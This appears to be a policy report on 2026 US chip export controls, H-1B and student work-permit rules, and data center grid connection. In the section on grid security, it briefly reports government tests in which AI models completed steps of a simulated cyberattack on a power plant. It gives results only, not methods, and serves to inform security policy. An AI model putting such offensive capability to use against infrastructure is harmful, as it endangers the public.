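
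The strength of the objection also varies by country. Beijing was already limiting purchases of Nvidia chips to protect its own chipmakers, so little trust remained to be lost there. Customers in places like Singapore, India and the Gulf matter more, and they may accept a location check if it gets them more chips sooner. This is a reason to prefer Burga's approach to a plain requirement.

### Renting chips outside China

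A chip in a Thai data center passes a location check no matter who is using it. A Chinese developer can rent the chip over the internet, send in its data and download the finished model. Export controls mostly apply when somebody ships, resells or transfers an item, and the rented chip stays where it is. If the original shipment to Thailand was legal, renting the chip out generally needed no license.

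BIS now disputes part of that. In its November 2026 rule, it made claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster called these claims significant but contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data center operator that thought it was following the rules may therefore face questions about what it did before the November rule existed.

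The issue became prominent in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had obtained servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States does not sell to Chinese companies. Kratsios said this broke American export rules, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

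Kratsios made two separate accusations in that sentence. If Moonshot bought the servers for its own use, somebody broke the export controls. Using chips in Thailand may have been legal at the time, depending on who owned them and what the seller knew when it shipped them. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also distinguishes the purchases from the time rented on foreign clouds, and notes that Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well. The word "likely" leaves open how much the Thai chips contributed to Kimi K3.

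It is also unclear how much of Kimi K3's quality came from the chips. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, and had said that it targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Distillation lets a developer reach a given level of performance with less computing power. If both accusations are true, closing the rental route would have slowed Moonshot but not stopped the distillation.

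### The rule of November 16, 2026

BIS released a rule on remote access on November 16, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means that BIS enforces it while still accepting comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster set out the main terms:

- An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
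- "Significant" means a total processing score above 12 million, at one data center or across several that are linked to work as one.
- The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after it receives the chips.
- Data centers that already served them above the limit have 90 days from November 19 to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions".
- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license for advanced chips, whoever their customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

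The limit uses the same processing score as the controls on chip sales. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data center reaches the limit of 12 million with about 760 of them. A B300 scores 60,000, so 200 are enough, which is fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A data center at the limit is far too small to train a leading model, so the rule should make it much harder for a Chinese company to rent a large training cluster openly.

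The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights, a year and a half after the Commerce Department said it would. It also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. This change partly addresses the institute's August complaint that Chinese front companies could order chips from foreign factories.

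The rule has several gaps. A company that wants to run a finished model rather than train one can divide the work among many sites. Fifty unlinked data centers just below the limit would offer as much computing power as 10,000 B300s. An operator might also falsely claim that its sites are separate, and BIS would need technical evidence to disprove it.

The word "knowledge" creates a familiar problem, because an exporter that does not ask about a data center's customers is less likely to know that they are Chinese. Hidden owners are another problem, since a shell company in Singapore can rent chips as easily as buy them. A Chinese startup that really moves its headquarters abroad may also fall outside the definition.

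The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people are shown. These systems can run on the same chips that train language models, so BIS would have to know what a rented chip is computing, which is harder than knowing where it is. The rule applies to exports and to later transfers abroad. A Chinese company that rents chips in an American data center is not exporting anything, so the rule also appears to leave out chips that never leave the United States.

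It is also uncertain whether BIS will enforce the rule strictly. BIS (2026) said in an unusual press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The people who apply the rule may therefore be less familiar with it than usual, and perhaps less committed to it.

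The rule also gives the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026). The administration released the rule shortly before a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. A future agreement with China could weaken it quickly, because BIS can change export controls without the usual procedure. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make this harder by putting limits on remote access into law.

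### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The rule came out during a scandal about Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. Commerce Department investigators began examining the company in 2024 because they suspected it was routing chips to China. As of December 1, 2026, there were no public charges or court filings, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed an investigation, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

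The most serious claims come from unnamed officials, who told *The New York Times* that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The Justice Department later took over the case at its own request. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), Jensen Huang of Nvidia had acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. A headline in The Information linked the relationship to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. No court or investigating body has publicly found that the relationship led to illegal sales.

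Huang had earlier said there was "no evidence" that anyone was diverting chips, according to a campaign page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In an 11-hour closed interview with House members, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that a Republican senator then demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company.

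Those letters matter because the law treats a willful violation much more harshly than ignorance. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused Huang of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). The accusation is not a legal finding, but it echoes Grunewald and Fist's 2025 criticism that exporters benefit from knowing as little as possible about their final customers.

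In Congress, the affair mainly weakened Nvidia's opposition to new controls. Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, long before the scandal. Later that year, Nvidia helped remove a similar measure from the defense bill at the last stage. In December 2026, the chairman of the Senate banking committee approved the act and two related bills shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang. Faisal reported that Senator Jim Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill, and added, "now you're saying you're for it?"

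## The disputes over H-1B visas and student work permits, 2025 to 2026

The AI Action Plan left out immigration, but in September 2025 the Trump administration began a rapid series of changes to the rules for skilled foreign workers. It charged companies $100,000 to bring in new H-1B workers, changed how it chose among applicants, and proposed higher minimum wages and two more six-figure fees. The Institute for Progress criticized each of these measures. It also disagreed with many employers, because it thought the old lottery chose workers badly and that companies underpaid many of the people they sponsored.

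### How the lottery works

Congress caps new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Universities and some nonprofits are exempt, so the cap mainly limits companies. Each March, employers register the workers they want, and USCIS, the federal immigration agency, selects some of them. For fiscal 2026, it received 343,981 registrations and selected about 120,000, more than the cap because many selections don't lead to an approved petition. A typical worker therefore had about a 35 percent chance of being selected.

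Until 2026, H-1B applicants were selected at random, with a separate draw for people with American advanced degrees. An AI company offering $300,000 had the same chance as an outsourcing company offering $70,000. In a comment to USCIS, the Institute for Progress endorsed "reforming (or preferably ending)" the lottery. Jeremy Neufeld, its director of immigration policy, had recommended in January 2025 that the government rank applicants by pay, adjusted for age and location. Pay is an imperfect measure of talent, since startup founders often take low salaries, but employers cannot easily fake it because they have to pay the salary they offer.

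### The $100,000 payment

Trump's proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, took effect on September 21, 2025. It barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employers paid $100,000. Trump relied on two sections of immigration law that let a president restrict the entry of foreigners. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, argued in *More on Trump's $100,000 H-1B Proclamation* that a power to impose "any restrictions he may deem to be appropriate" could include a payment.

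USCIS then limited the fee to workers who were abroad or had to leave the country before a decision, so most foreign graduates of American universities could avoid it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Grads Seeking H-1B Status Avoid $100,000 Trump Fee*. Neufeld pointed out that a multinational company could also avoid it by bringing an employee in on an L visa, which is for transfers within a company, and then switching the employee to an H-1B.

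Employers mostly stopped using the H-1B to hire from abroad. Petitions for workers outside the country fell by 91 percent. The administration reported a little over 700 approvals for which the fee had been paid, and those payments would have raised about $70 million.

Twenty states sued over the fee, and Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In July, an appeals court in Boston refused to pause the ruling, saying the administration had not shown it was likely to prove its authority to impose the fee (Mehta, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*). Trump still extended the proclamation to September 21, 2027, so the government could resume collecting the fee if a higher court sides with it.

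### Why wage levels can favor outsourcing companies

On September 24, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed replacing the random draw with a weighted one. Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Finalizes Wage Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule, Effective Feb. 27, 2026* records that the department published the final rule on December 29, in time for the March 2026 registrations. Each worker now gets as many entries as the number of their Labor Department wage level, from one at Level I to four at Level IV.

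The Labor Department created these levels to set minimum pay. They describe seniority within one occupation and area, from "entry" at Level I to "fully competent" at Level IV, so they are a poor way to compare people in different occupations. An experienced worker in a low-paying field can be at Level IV while a young AI engineer earning several times as much is at Level II.

Neufeld's paper for the Institute for Progress, *The “Wage Level” Mirage* (2025), illustrates the problem with real petitions. OpenAI offered a technical staff member with a PhD $280,000, a Level II wage. Another employer offered a landscape architect $36,090, a Level IV wage. Under the new rule, the architect would get four lottery entries and the OpenAI employee two. If each entry had a 20 percent chance, the architect would win 59 percent of the time and the OpenAI employee 36 percent. Neufeld acknowledges that these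 cases are not typical.

To find the typical effect, Neufeld linked records of H-1B registrations and petitions from fiscal 2021 to 2024 with the wage levels in Labor Department files. Bloomberg had obtained the H-1B records by suing the government. Because the old lottery was random, its winners were a fair sample of all entrants. Neufeld drew new winners from that sample 1,000 times for each year under two rules. The table gives the average change from the random lottery.

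| | Weighting by wage level | Ranking by actual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Visas for large outsourcing companies | Up 8% | Down more than 60% |
| Visas for international students | Down 7% | Up 7% |
| Visas for people with PhDs | Up 22% | Up 148% |
| Median salary | Up 3%, to $95,000 | Up 52%, to $140,000 |

Outsourcing companies such as Infosys and Cognizant gain because they mostly register mid-career staff at Levels II and III, while other employers register more people at Level I. New graduates usually start at Level I or II, even on six-figure salaries.

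The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, got a result more favorable to the government's rule. Its paper *The Experience Benchmarking Alternative to the 2026 H-1B Prevailing Wage Rule* (2026) estimates that weighting by the existing levels raises median pay by 11 percent and barely lowers the share of former students, from 43.3 to 43.0 percent. The group simulated only fiscal 2024, with a synthetic pool of applicants, which may explain some of the difference. It did not publish a result for outsourcing companies.

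WR Immigration's *H-1B Cap Reached* reported that registrations for the first weighted selection fell by 38.5 percent, to 211,600, and that 71.5 percent of the workers selected had American advanced degrees, up from 57 percent a year earlier. According to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026), the administration said registrations by large outsourcing companies had dropped from 24,946 to 2,055. These results look like the opposite of Neufeld's forecast, but they don't isolate the effect of the weighting, because the $100,000 payment was still in force in March and had the greatest effect on companies that hire from abroad.

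Neufeld had assumed that employers would keep registering the same kinds of people, but warned that they might not. Employers can also reach a higher wage level on the same salary by relabeling a job, for example by calling a software developer a computer programmer, an occupation with lower prevailing wages. Penn Wharton estimated that 61 percent of registrations could move up a level if employers switched them to one of the five most similar occupations.

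Any ranking also carries a legal risk. Immigration law requires that workers under the cap receive visas in the order employers file their petitions, so an opponent can argue that only Congress may put some applicants ahead of others. That argument would apply equally to the ranking by pay that Neufeld preferred.

### Benchmarking wages by experience

On March 27, 2026, the Labor Department proposed raising the four wage levels that determine minimum pay for H-1B workers. By law, an employer must pay an H-1B worker at least the "prevailing wage" for the job and location. The department sets this wage at the 17th, 34th, 50th or 67th percentile of pay for the occupation and area, and it proposed moving these levels to the 34th, 52nd, 70th and 88th percentiles. The change would also apply to most employment-based green cards.

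The institute objected that the department would still not be comparing the pay of similar workers. The department's pay survey does not record education or experience, and employers choose the wage level by describing the job rather than the person they want to hire. Congress told the department in 2004 that wage levels should reflect experience, education and supervision.

The Institute for Progress' *A Prescription for Fixing the Prevailing Wage System* (2026) backs an alternative called "experience benchmarking", on which the department had also asked for comments. An employer would have to pay at least what the median native-born American earns in the same occupation and area with the same education and experience. The calculation has three steps:

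1. Use the Census Bureau's American Community Survey to estimate how pay in an occupation changes with education and potential experience, which is a person's age minus years of schooling minus six. A 40-year-old with 18 years of schooling has 16 years of potential experience.
2. Turn the estimate into a ratio that shows how much more or less such a person earns than the typical worker in that occupation.
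3. Multiply the median wage for the occupation and area by that ratio.

The result is the minimum, or Level I. The higher levels apply the same ratio to the 62nd, 75th and 90th percentiles. Penn Wharton calculated the minimum for a computer systems analyst in Philadelphia with a bachelor's degree. It is currently $69,971, and the department's main proposal would raise it to $85,106 for everyone. With experience benchmarking, the minimum would start at $75,150 for a new graduate and pass $85,106 within a few years.

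Two petitions from fiscal 2024 show why the institute prefers this. Nvidia offered $225,000 to a 31-year-old computer scientist with a PhD, about $22,600 more than similar Americans earned. Cognizant offered $74,443 to a 39-year-old engineer in Texas with a master's degree, about $13,400 less than similar Americans earned. Both were Level II jobs. Under the department's main proposal, the Cognizant offer would pass but the Nvidia offer would fail, because it was below the 52nd percentile for a very well-paid occupation. Nvidia could presumably afford to raise its offer, but a startup might not be able to.

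The institute applied both tests to new H-1B workers from fiscal 2022 to 2024. It found that 53.6 percent earned less than the median for comparable Americans. The main proposal would have misclassified 30.8 percent of cases. In 17.2 percent of cases it would have accepted workers who were underpaid by this standard, and in 13.6 percent it would have rejected workers who were not. The institute defined the correct result as the one that experience benchmarking gives, so experience benchmarking scores 100 percent. The definition is also strict, since half of comparable Americans earn less than the median. Experience benchmarking uses potential experience, which counts every year since school as work, so it would require too high a salary for someone who changed careers or took years off to raise children.

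Penn Wharton's simulation supports part of the institute's case. Experience benchmarking combined with the weighted lottery would raise the average pay of selected workers by 24.7 percent over the random lottery, compared with 18.4 percent for the department's main proposal. The share of selected workers who had been foreign students would rise to 52.4 percent instead of falling slightly.

But it would exclude 56 percent of existing registrations unless employers offered more, compared with 21 percent under the main proposal. The median excluded job would need a raise of about 26 percent. PhDs' share of the visas would grow by 0.8 percentage points instead of 3.3, an awkward result for a think tank that had criticized the weighted lottery partly for selecting too few PhDs. A PhD earning the typical PhD salary would be at Level I, with one entry, the same as someone with a bachelor's degree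 earning the typical salary for that degree.

Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026) reported that the Labor Department's rule was in final review at the White House budget office by November 12. Because the department had asked for comments on experience benchmarking, it could adopt that approach in the final rule without restarting the rulemaking process.

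### The case that H-1B workers undercut Americans

The best evidence for restriction comes from the economist George Borjas (2026), who matched H-1B petitions to the American Community Survey in a working paper and found that H-1B workers earned 16 percent less than comparable natives. *The H-1B Wage Gap*, Jenkins's summary for the restrictionist group NumbersUSA, uses the 15 percent figure from a revised version of the paper and puts the saving to an employer at more than $100,000 over a six-year visa. That saving is about right for a job that pays an American $125,000.

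Other economists disputed the size of the gap. Jiaxin He and Adam Ozimek corrected what they considered errors in Borjas's work and found a gap of 5 percent. Michael Clemens made more corrections and found that H-1B workers earned 6 percent *more* than comparable natives. None of these averages is very reliable, because they change so much with the method.

The typical pay gap appears small by the institute's own figure. It found that 53.6 percent of H-1B workers earn less than the median for similar Americans, compared with about 50 percent if there were no gap. But the gap varies widely between employers and between age groups. In a January letter to the White House, the Institute for Progress (2026) reported that most H-1B computer programmers aged 25 to 29 earned more than natives of similar age, while 77 percent of those aged 40 to 44 earned less, with a median shortfall of $14,000.

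On this point the institute is closer to the restrictionists than to some supporters of immigration. David Bier of the libertarian Cato Institute claimed that every H-1B employer offers at least the average market wage. The institute replied that Bier's only evidence was that the law requires employers to do so.

The Economic Policy Institute, which had opposed a longer Schedule A on behalf of American workers, welcomed the Labor Department's increase but wanted a higher minimum, at the 50th percentile for every job. It argued that this would be simpler than experience benchmarking and harder to manipulate through job descriptions. The Institute for Progress answered that 15 percent of H-1B workers paid above the median for their occupation still earn less than comparable Americans, and that a flat minimum would shut out young workers who earn less than the median only because they are new.

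Displacement is harder to measure than pay. The Economic Policy Institute found that half of the 30 largest H-1B employers were outsourcing companies, which place workers at their clients' offices and sometimes move the jobs abroad later. This is good evidence of how companies use the visa, but not of how many Americans lost work as a result. In September 2026 the administration ordered agencies to scrutinize H-1B employers that had laid off American workers, according to Law360's *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits*.

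The fall in H-1B hiring from abroad has not visibly helped American graduates so far. Legal 500 noted that unemployment among recent graduates fell from 5.8 to 5.7 percent between September 2025 and June 2026, while the share working in jobs that don't need a degree rose slightly. This is a weak test because nine months is a short time and the program is small relative to the labor market.

The institute also cites research by Giovanni Peri, Kevin Shih and Chad Sparber, who attributed 30 to 50 percent of American productivity growth between 1990 and 2010 to science and engineering workers who came through the H-1B program. That is a remarkably large effect for a program of this size, and building a policy on this estimate alone would be unwise.

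An economic model by Hegarty and Mehra (2026) gives some support to the institute's view that choosing better workers is preferable to charging employers more for them. In the model, selecting workers by wage raises the average productivity of foreign hires by about 4.7 percent with little harm to skilled Americans' pay. Raising employers' costs enough to get the same improvement reduces both the employment and the wages of skilled Americans, because companies create fewer jobs.

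### The $103,265 fee

In August 2026 DHS proposed a fee of $103,265 on every petition under the cap. Unlike the 2025 payment, it would apply to foreign graduates already in the United States. DHS calculated the fee by dividing about $8.8 billion, its estimate of certain costs of the legal immigration system, by 85,000 visas. About 64 percent of the money would go to agencies other than USCIS, including the immigration courts.

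The department relied on a law that lets it charge fees to recover the full cost of "adjudication and naturalization services". The Institute for Progress argued in a Q&A that this phrase covers deciding applications but not border inspection or deportation, which the same law lists separately. Agencies also generally may not add outside money to what Congress has given them unless a statute clearly allows it. Including existing charges, a typical employer would pay $106,860, about 175 times what USCIS estimates it costs to process the petition.

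This objection is strong but untested. A similar rule that would have sent USCIS fees to the immigration enforcement agency ICE never took effect. A court blocked it because the acting head of DHS had not been properly appointed, so the court did not decide how far the power to charge fees extends.

The department also assumed that employers would still use all 85,000 visas. The institute collected five estimates of how a fee of about $100,000 would affect demand. The first three use Borjas's model, in which a company that saves more on wages is willing to pay a higher fee.

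| Basis of the estimate | Fall in demand | Effect on the 85,000 visas |
|---|---|---|
| Borjas: H-1B workers earn 16% less | 63% | Cap just filled |
| Ozimek and He: 5% less | About 70% | 13% fewer |
| Clemens: 6% more | 78% | 38% fewer |
| Response to the 2025 payment | 91% | 75% fewer |
| Institute's survey of employers, July 2026 | 77.5% | 36% fewer |

(The 70 percent is implied by the institute's other figures.)

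So many employers lose the H-1B lottery that demand can fall a long way before any visa goes unused. The institute put demand at about 243,000 workers, so it would have to fall by 65 percent before fewer than 85,000 visas were issued. But registrations had already fallen sharply by March 2026, partly because of the first charge, so demand may have less room to fall than this figure suggests.

Three of the five estimates share a model, so the five are not fully independent. Employers who answered the survey had an interest in predicting severe harm. The 91 percent fall came from a charge that companies could avoid by hiring people already in the country, but they could not avoid the new fee that way. A fall of 13 to 38 percent in visas is therefore more plausible than one of 75 percent.

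The department's own analysis is much weaker. To measure how fees affect demand, USCIS compared the number of petitions each company filed with the *total* fees it paid. A company that files 100 petitions pays roughly 100 times as much as a company that files one, so in this comparison fees and petitions will always appear to rise together, whether or not higher fees deter employers.

The policy is also contradictory. DHS defends the fee partly as a way to protect American workers, which works only if companies sponsor fewer foreigners, but to raise $8.8 billion it needs them to sponsor as many as before. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) made the same point.

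The institute does not object to a high price in principle. It suggested that, if Congress allowed it, USCIS could start at $103,265 and lower the fee in rounds until employers had committed to all 85,000 visas. Everyone would pay the same final price. This would raise as much money as possible while still filling the cap, and officials would not have to guess the right price in advance. Like any ranking by pay, it would also have the drawback of favoring rich companies over startups. The Cato Institute (2026), by contrast, called both six-figure charges taxes and said the first was illegal.

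The comment period on the fee closed on September 24, 2026. If DHS makes the fee final, the legal question will probably go to court before the next registrations in the spring.

### Fees and taxes on student work permits

Most foreign graduates reach the H-1B through Optional Practical Training (OPT). It allows them to work in their field for up to 12 months after graduation, and science and engineering graduates can get another 24 months, as Visa Lawyer Blog explains. The extra time gives them more chances in the lottery. At the old odds of 35 percent, a graduate who entered three times had a better than 70 percent chance of winning at least once.

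In late August 2026 the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted press reports that the administration was considering a $100,000 fee on OPT. By October 12 the Institute for Progress had published a report opposing a DHS proposal to charge science and engineering graduates. DHS created OPT by regulation, so an administration can restrict it more easily than a visa that Congress wrote into law. But the administration still needs a statute that allows the fee. If DHS relies on its power to recover the cost of deciding applications, it will have trouble explaining how processing one work permit could cost $100,000.

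The fee could affect AI companies more than the H-1B charges do. According to City Journal, 72 percent of the immigrant founders of top AI companies came to the United States on student visas. In a survey by the institute and NAFSA, an association for international education, 54 percent of current international students said they would not have chosen the United States without OPT. People often overstate their answers in surveys, especially about a benefit they want to keep, but losing even half that share of students would seriously hurt American graduate programs.

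The institute does not defend every advantage that employers get from OPT. Many graduates on these permits and their employers are exempt from Social Security and Medicare taxes. Each side normally pays 7.65 percent, so a company saves $7,650 by hiring one of these graduates instead of an American at a salary of $100,000. Neufeld and Violet Buxton-Walsh wanted Congress to end the exemption, which would remove a subsidy for employers and one of the restrictionists' better arguments against OPT. They expected this to raise $27–36 billion, but that estimate presumably depends on OPT staying near its present size, so a $100,000 fee would leave much less to tax.

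Neufeld also wants the government to recruit top scientists directly, an idea the institute had already put to the White House in March 2025.

### How far the institute's ideas got

DHS kept the wage levels in its final rule on the weighted lottery, although Neufeld had argued against them in *The Wall Street Journal* and on a *New York Times* podcast. Other opponents used the institute's analysis. The Economic Innovation Group (2025), for example, referred readers to it for the finding about outsourcing companies.

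Its influence on the Labor Department's proposal is much easier to see. On January 12, 2026, the institute wrote to the White House office that reviews regulations, asking it to send back any rule that kept the same percentiles for every occupation. Two days later, the Institute for Progress' staff presentation *Evidence-based prevailing wage reform* (2026) used the name "Experience Benchmarking". Ten weeks later, the department offered an alternative with the same name and main idea. The unusual name, specific method and timing together are better evidence of influence than anything in the AI Action Plan.

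The department did change the method. *Improving the integrity of worker protections with evidence-based prevailing wage reform* (Neufeld and Nice, 2026) proposed linking tax returns to employment records, which would have shown people's real work histories. The department instead used the Census survey, which is easier to get but requires inferring experience from age.

The institute then tried to persuade the department to adopt the alternative as the final rule. In its formal comments in May, the Institute for Progress (2026) told the department that only experience benchmarking could achieve the rule's aims, and in July it published a guide for officials, *Experience Matters* (2026). If the department issues its main proposal instead, the institute will have gotten the government to consider its idea but will not have changed what employers have to pay.

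The institute has had no clear success on fees. The states and the courts stopped the $100,000 payment, and there is no good evidence that the institute's work affected the ruling. Its legal analysis of the $103,265 fee may be more useful, because anyone who sues over that fee can use the argument.

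## Grid connection, local opposition and the permitting bill, 2026

In early 2025 the institute's staff saw slow permits and a shortage of power as the main obstacles to building data centers in the United States. By 2026 local opposition was another. In August IFP cited a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed having a data center built nearby. From January to March 2026, dozens of planned projects, together worth billions of dollars, were delayed or could not go ahead.

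As of August, fourteen states and many local governments were considering temporary bans on new data centers. New York had paused permits for new hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that run cloud and AI services, and Texas had halted new grid approvals until it finished an audit. Several senators had proposed temporary national bans.

Some of this is weak evidence of a general turn against data centers. A state can be "considering" a moratorium because a few legislators introduced a bill, and people who oppose a data center near their homes may not mind one in the next state. The pauses in New York and Texas are stronger evidence, especially since Texas usually welcomes construction.

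Residents object to data centers' water use, land use, air pollution from backup generators and effect on electricity prices, according to *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026). The *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Discussion Draft*, from Sen. Markey's office, would fund air and water monitoring and measures against noise.

Some evidence supports the worry about prices. In PJM, the grid region that runs from New Jersey to Illinois, capacity payments rose about 1,000 percent in two years, according to the Institute for Progress's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). Customers make these payments so that enough power plants are available at the busiest times. They are only part of an electricity bill, so bills rose by much less. A March working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also found that new data centers had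 raised wholesale prices in the areas where they cluster, because limited connections there force them to draw on older, more expensive power plants.

### Why a flexible data center can connect sooner

Utilities have far more requests to connect from large customers than they can handle. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, reported about 70 gigawatts of these requests in February 2026, nearly three times the highest demand it has ever served. American Electric Power had about 190 gigawatts in its queue in May, but expected to add only 63 gigawatts by 2030. Many requests will never become data centers, because a developer can apply in several places for one project. Utilities still have to study them.

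Before a grid operator connects a large customer, it checks whether its lines and power plants could serve that customer during the busiest hours of the year. If not, the customer has to wait for upgrades, although much of the existing capacity sits idle at other times. A data center that can cut its demand during the busiest hours may not need to wait.

Suppose a region can deliver 10,000 megawatts, and existing customers use up to 9,800 on the hottest afternoons. A data center that needs 500 megawatts would push the peak to 10,300, so the region would first have to add 300 megawatts of capacity, which could take years. But suppose existing customers use more than 9,500 megawatts in only 60 hours a year. The data center could then connect right away and cut its demand by up to 300 megawatts in those hours. It would give up at most 18,000 of the 4.38 million megawatt-hours it would otherwise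 use in a year, or 0.4 percent, about as much as it would use in a day and a half.

The data center could cut its draw from the grid by pausing a training run, moving work to another site or switching to batteries. It could also run diesel generators, but that would add to the air pollution residents complain about, probably on hot days when the air is already bad.

This method also works less well each time a region uses it. With a second data center of the same size, the region would run short whenever existing customers used more than 9,000 megawatts, which happens much more often. At the peak, the two data centers would have to give up 800 of their 1,000 megawatts. Flexibility can get some data centers connected years earlier, but it cannot replace new power plants and lines.

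Grid planners have mostly ignored data centers' ability to reduce their demand on the grid. *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that many regions model data centers as inflexible loads, like steel mills, even when the sites have their own generators or storage. Planners have some reason for caution, because a data center that promises to cut its demand and then doesn't could cause a blackout. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* suggests faster connections only for data centers whose flexibility the grid operator can verify in real time.

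Texas has used a similar approach for power plants, connecting them first and managing problems afterwards. The median power project there took four years from its connection request to operation, compared with five years in New York and more than six and a half in California, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Speed Grid Connection Using ‘Smart AI Fast Lanes’ and Competitive Prizes*. Land and local permits also differ between these states, so the grid rules probably explain only part of the gap.

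### The June 2026 order

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. In 2025 the Energy Department asked it to write national rules for connecting large electricity users. The energy secretary can require FERC to consider a rule but not to adopt it, according to PYMNTS. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities, supported the request, while environmental groups condemned it as an attempt to get approval without scrutiny.

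FERC published 14 draft principles in October 2025 and received more than 3,500 pages of comments. The seventh was a faster route for customers that agree to curtailment, meaning the grid operator can tell them to use less power. The Institute for Progress strongly supported the principles in its comments.

In June 2026 FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for flexible large customers or reform them. The order is weaker than a national rule because each operator can propose different rules, and it doesn't cover regions without an independent grid operator, such as most of the Southeast.

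In August IFP asked Congress to extend the requirements to those regions and to set minimum rules for how long studies may take and who pays for upgrades. It also asked Congress to confirm that FERC has authority over these connections. States have traditionally regulated sales to the final customer, so a state or utility could challenge that authority in court.

### Faster connection in exchange for security

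Shortly before the June order, the institute proposed that FERC attach security conditions to the faster route. Ben Schifman wrote the proposal, according to the institute's newsletter. The institute had included an earlier version in its 2025 comments.

The proposal starts from an unusual feature of data centers, which is that their chips can stop or restart together in a fraction of a second. An aluminum smelter also uses a great deal of power, but its demand changes slowly enough for grid operators to react. Even in an early, fairly small training cluster, power use could swing by tens of megawatts when the chips paused to save their work. Some operators run otherwise useless calculations to keep demand steady, which can waste tens of millions of dollars' worth of energy a year at a gigawatt site.

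A hacker who took over the software that manages a data center's power use could cause such swings on purpose. In March 2026 the best AI model in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute completed an average of 1.4 of the 7 steps in a simulated attack on a power plant's cooling tower. In May a version of Claude Mythos completed all 7 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Success in a simulation doesn't prove that the model could disrupt a well-defended plant, but this is a large improvement for two months.

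The table shows the exchange. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the nonprofit that writes binding reliability standards for the grid under FERC's supervision.

| Party | What it would do | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data center owner | Cut demand when told to, secure the systems that control its power use, and have a third party confirm this before it switches on | A condition of its connection agreement |
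| Grid operator | Connect that data center faster than an ordinary large customer | Rules set by FERC under section 206 of the Federal Power Act |
| NERC | Write permanent security standards for large computing sites | An order from FERC under section 215(d)(5) of the same act |

Section 206 lets FERC replace a grid operator's rules if it finds them unreasonable. Under the new conditions, a data center would have to keep its power controls on a separate network from its office and AI computers. It would also have to restrict and log remote access by suppliers, protect its substations and backup power, and promptly tell the grid operator about any attack that could affect its power demand.

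The data centers would follow these interim rules until NERC's standards were ready. NERC planned to file its first standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026, but it was not prioritizing security in them. Schifman did not expect any of these standards to be enforceable before 2028.

The bargain makes sense for flexible data centers, because a hacker would want to control their ability to cut demand on command. But a data center that chose the ordinary route would not have to meet the interim conditions, even though a hacker could do just as much damage there. Schifman accepted this gap so that FERC could tie each new duty to a new benefit.

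"Security" also means something narrower here than in the institute's 2025 Special Compute Zones plan, which was meant to stop foreign governments from stealing AI models. A company could meet all of Schifman's conditions and still leave its model weights poorly protected.

FERC's June order matches the part of the bargain about faster grid connection fairly well. IFP's August report described the order only as a step on flexible service and mentioned no security conditions, so FERC probably did not adopt them.

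### The permitting law

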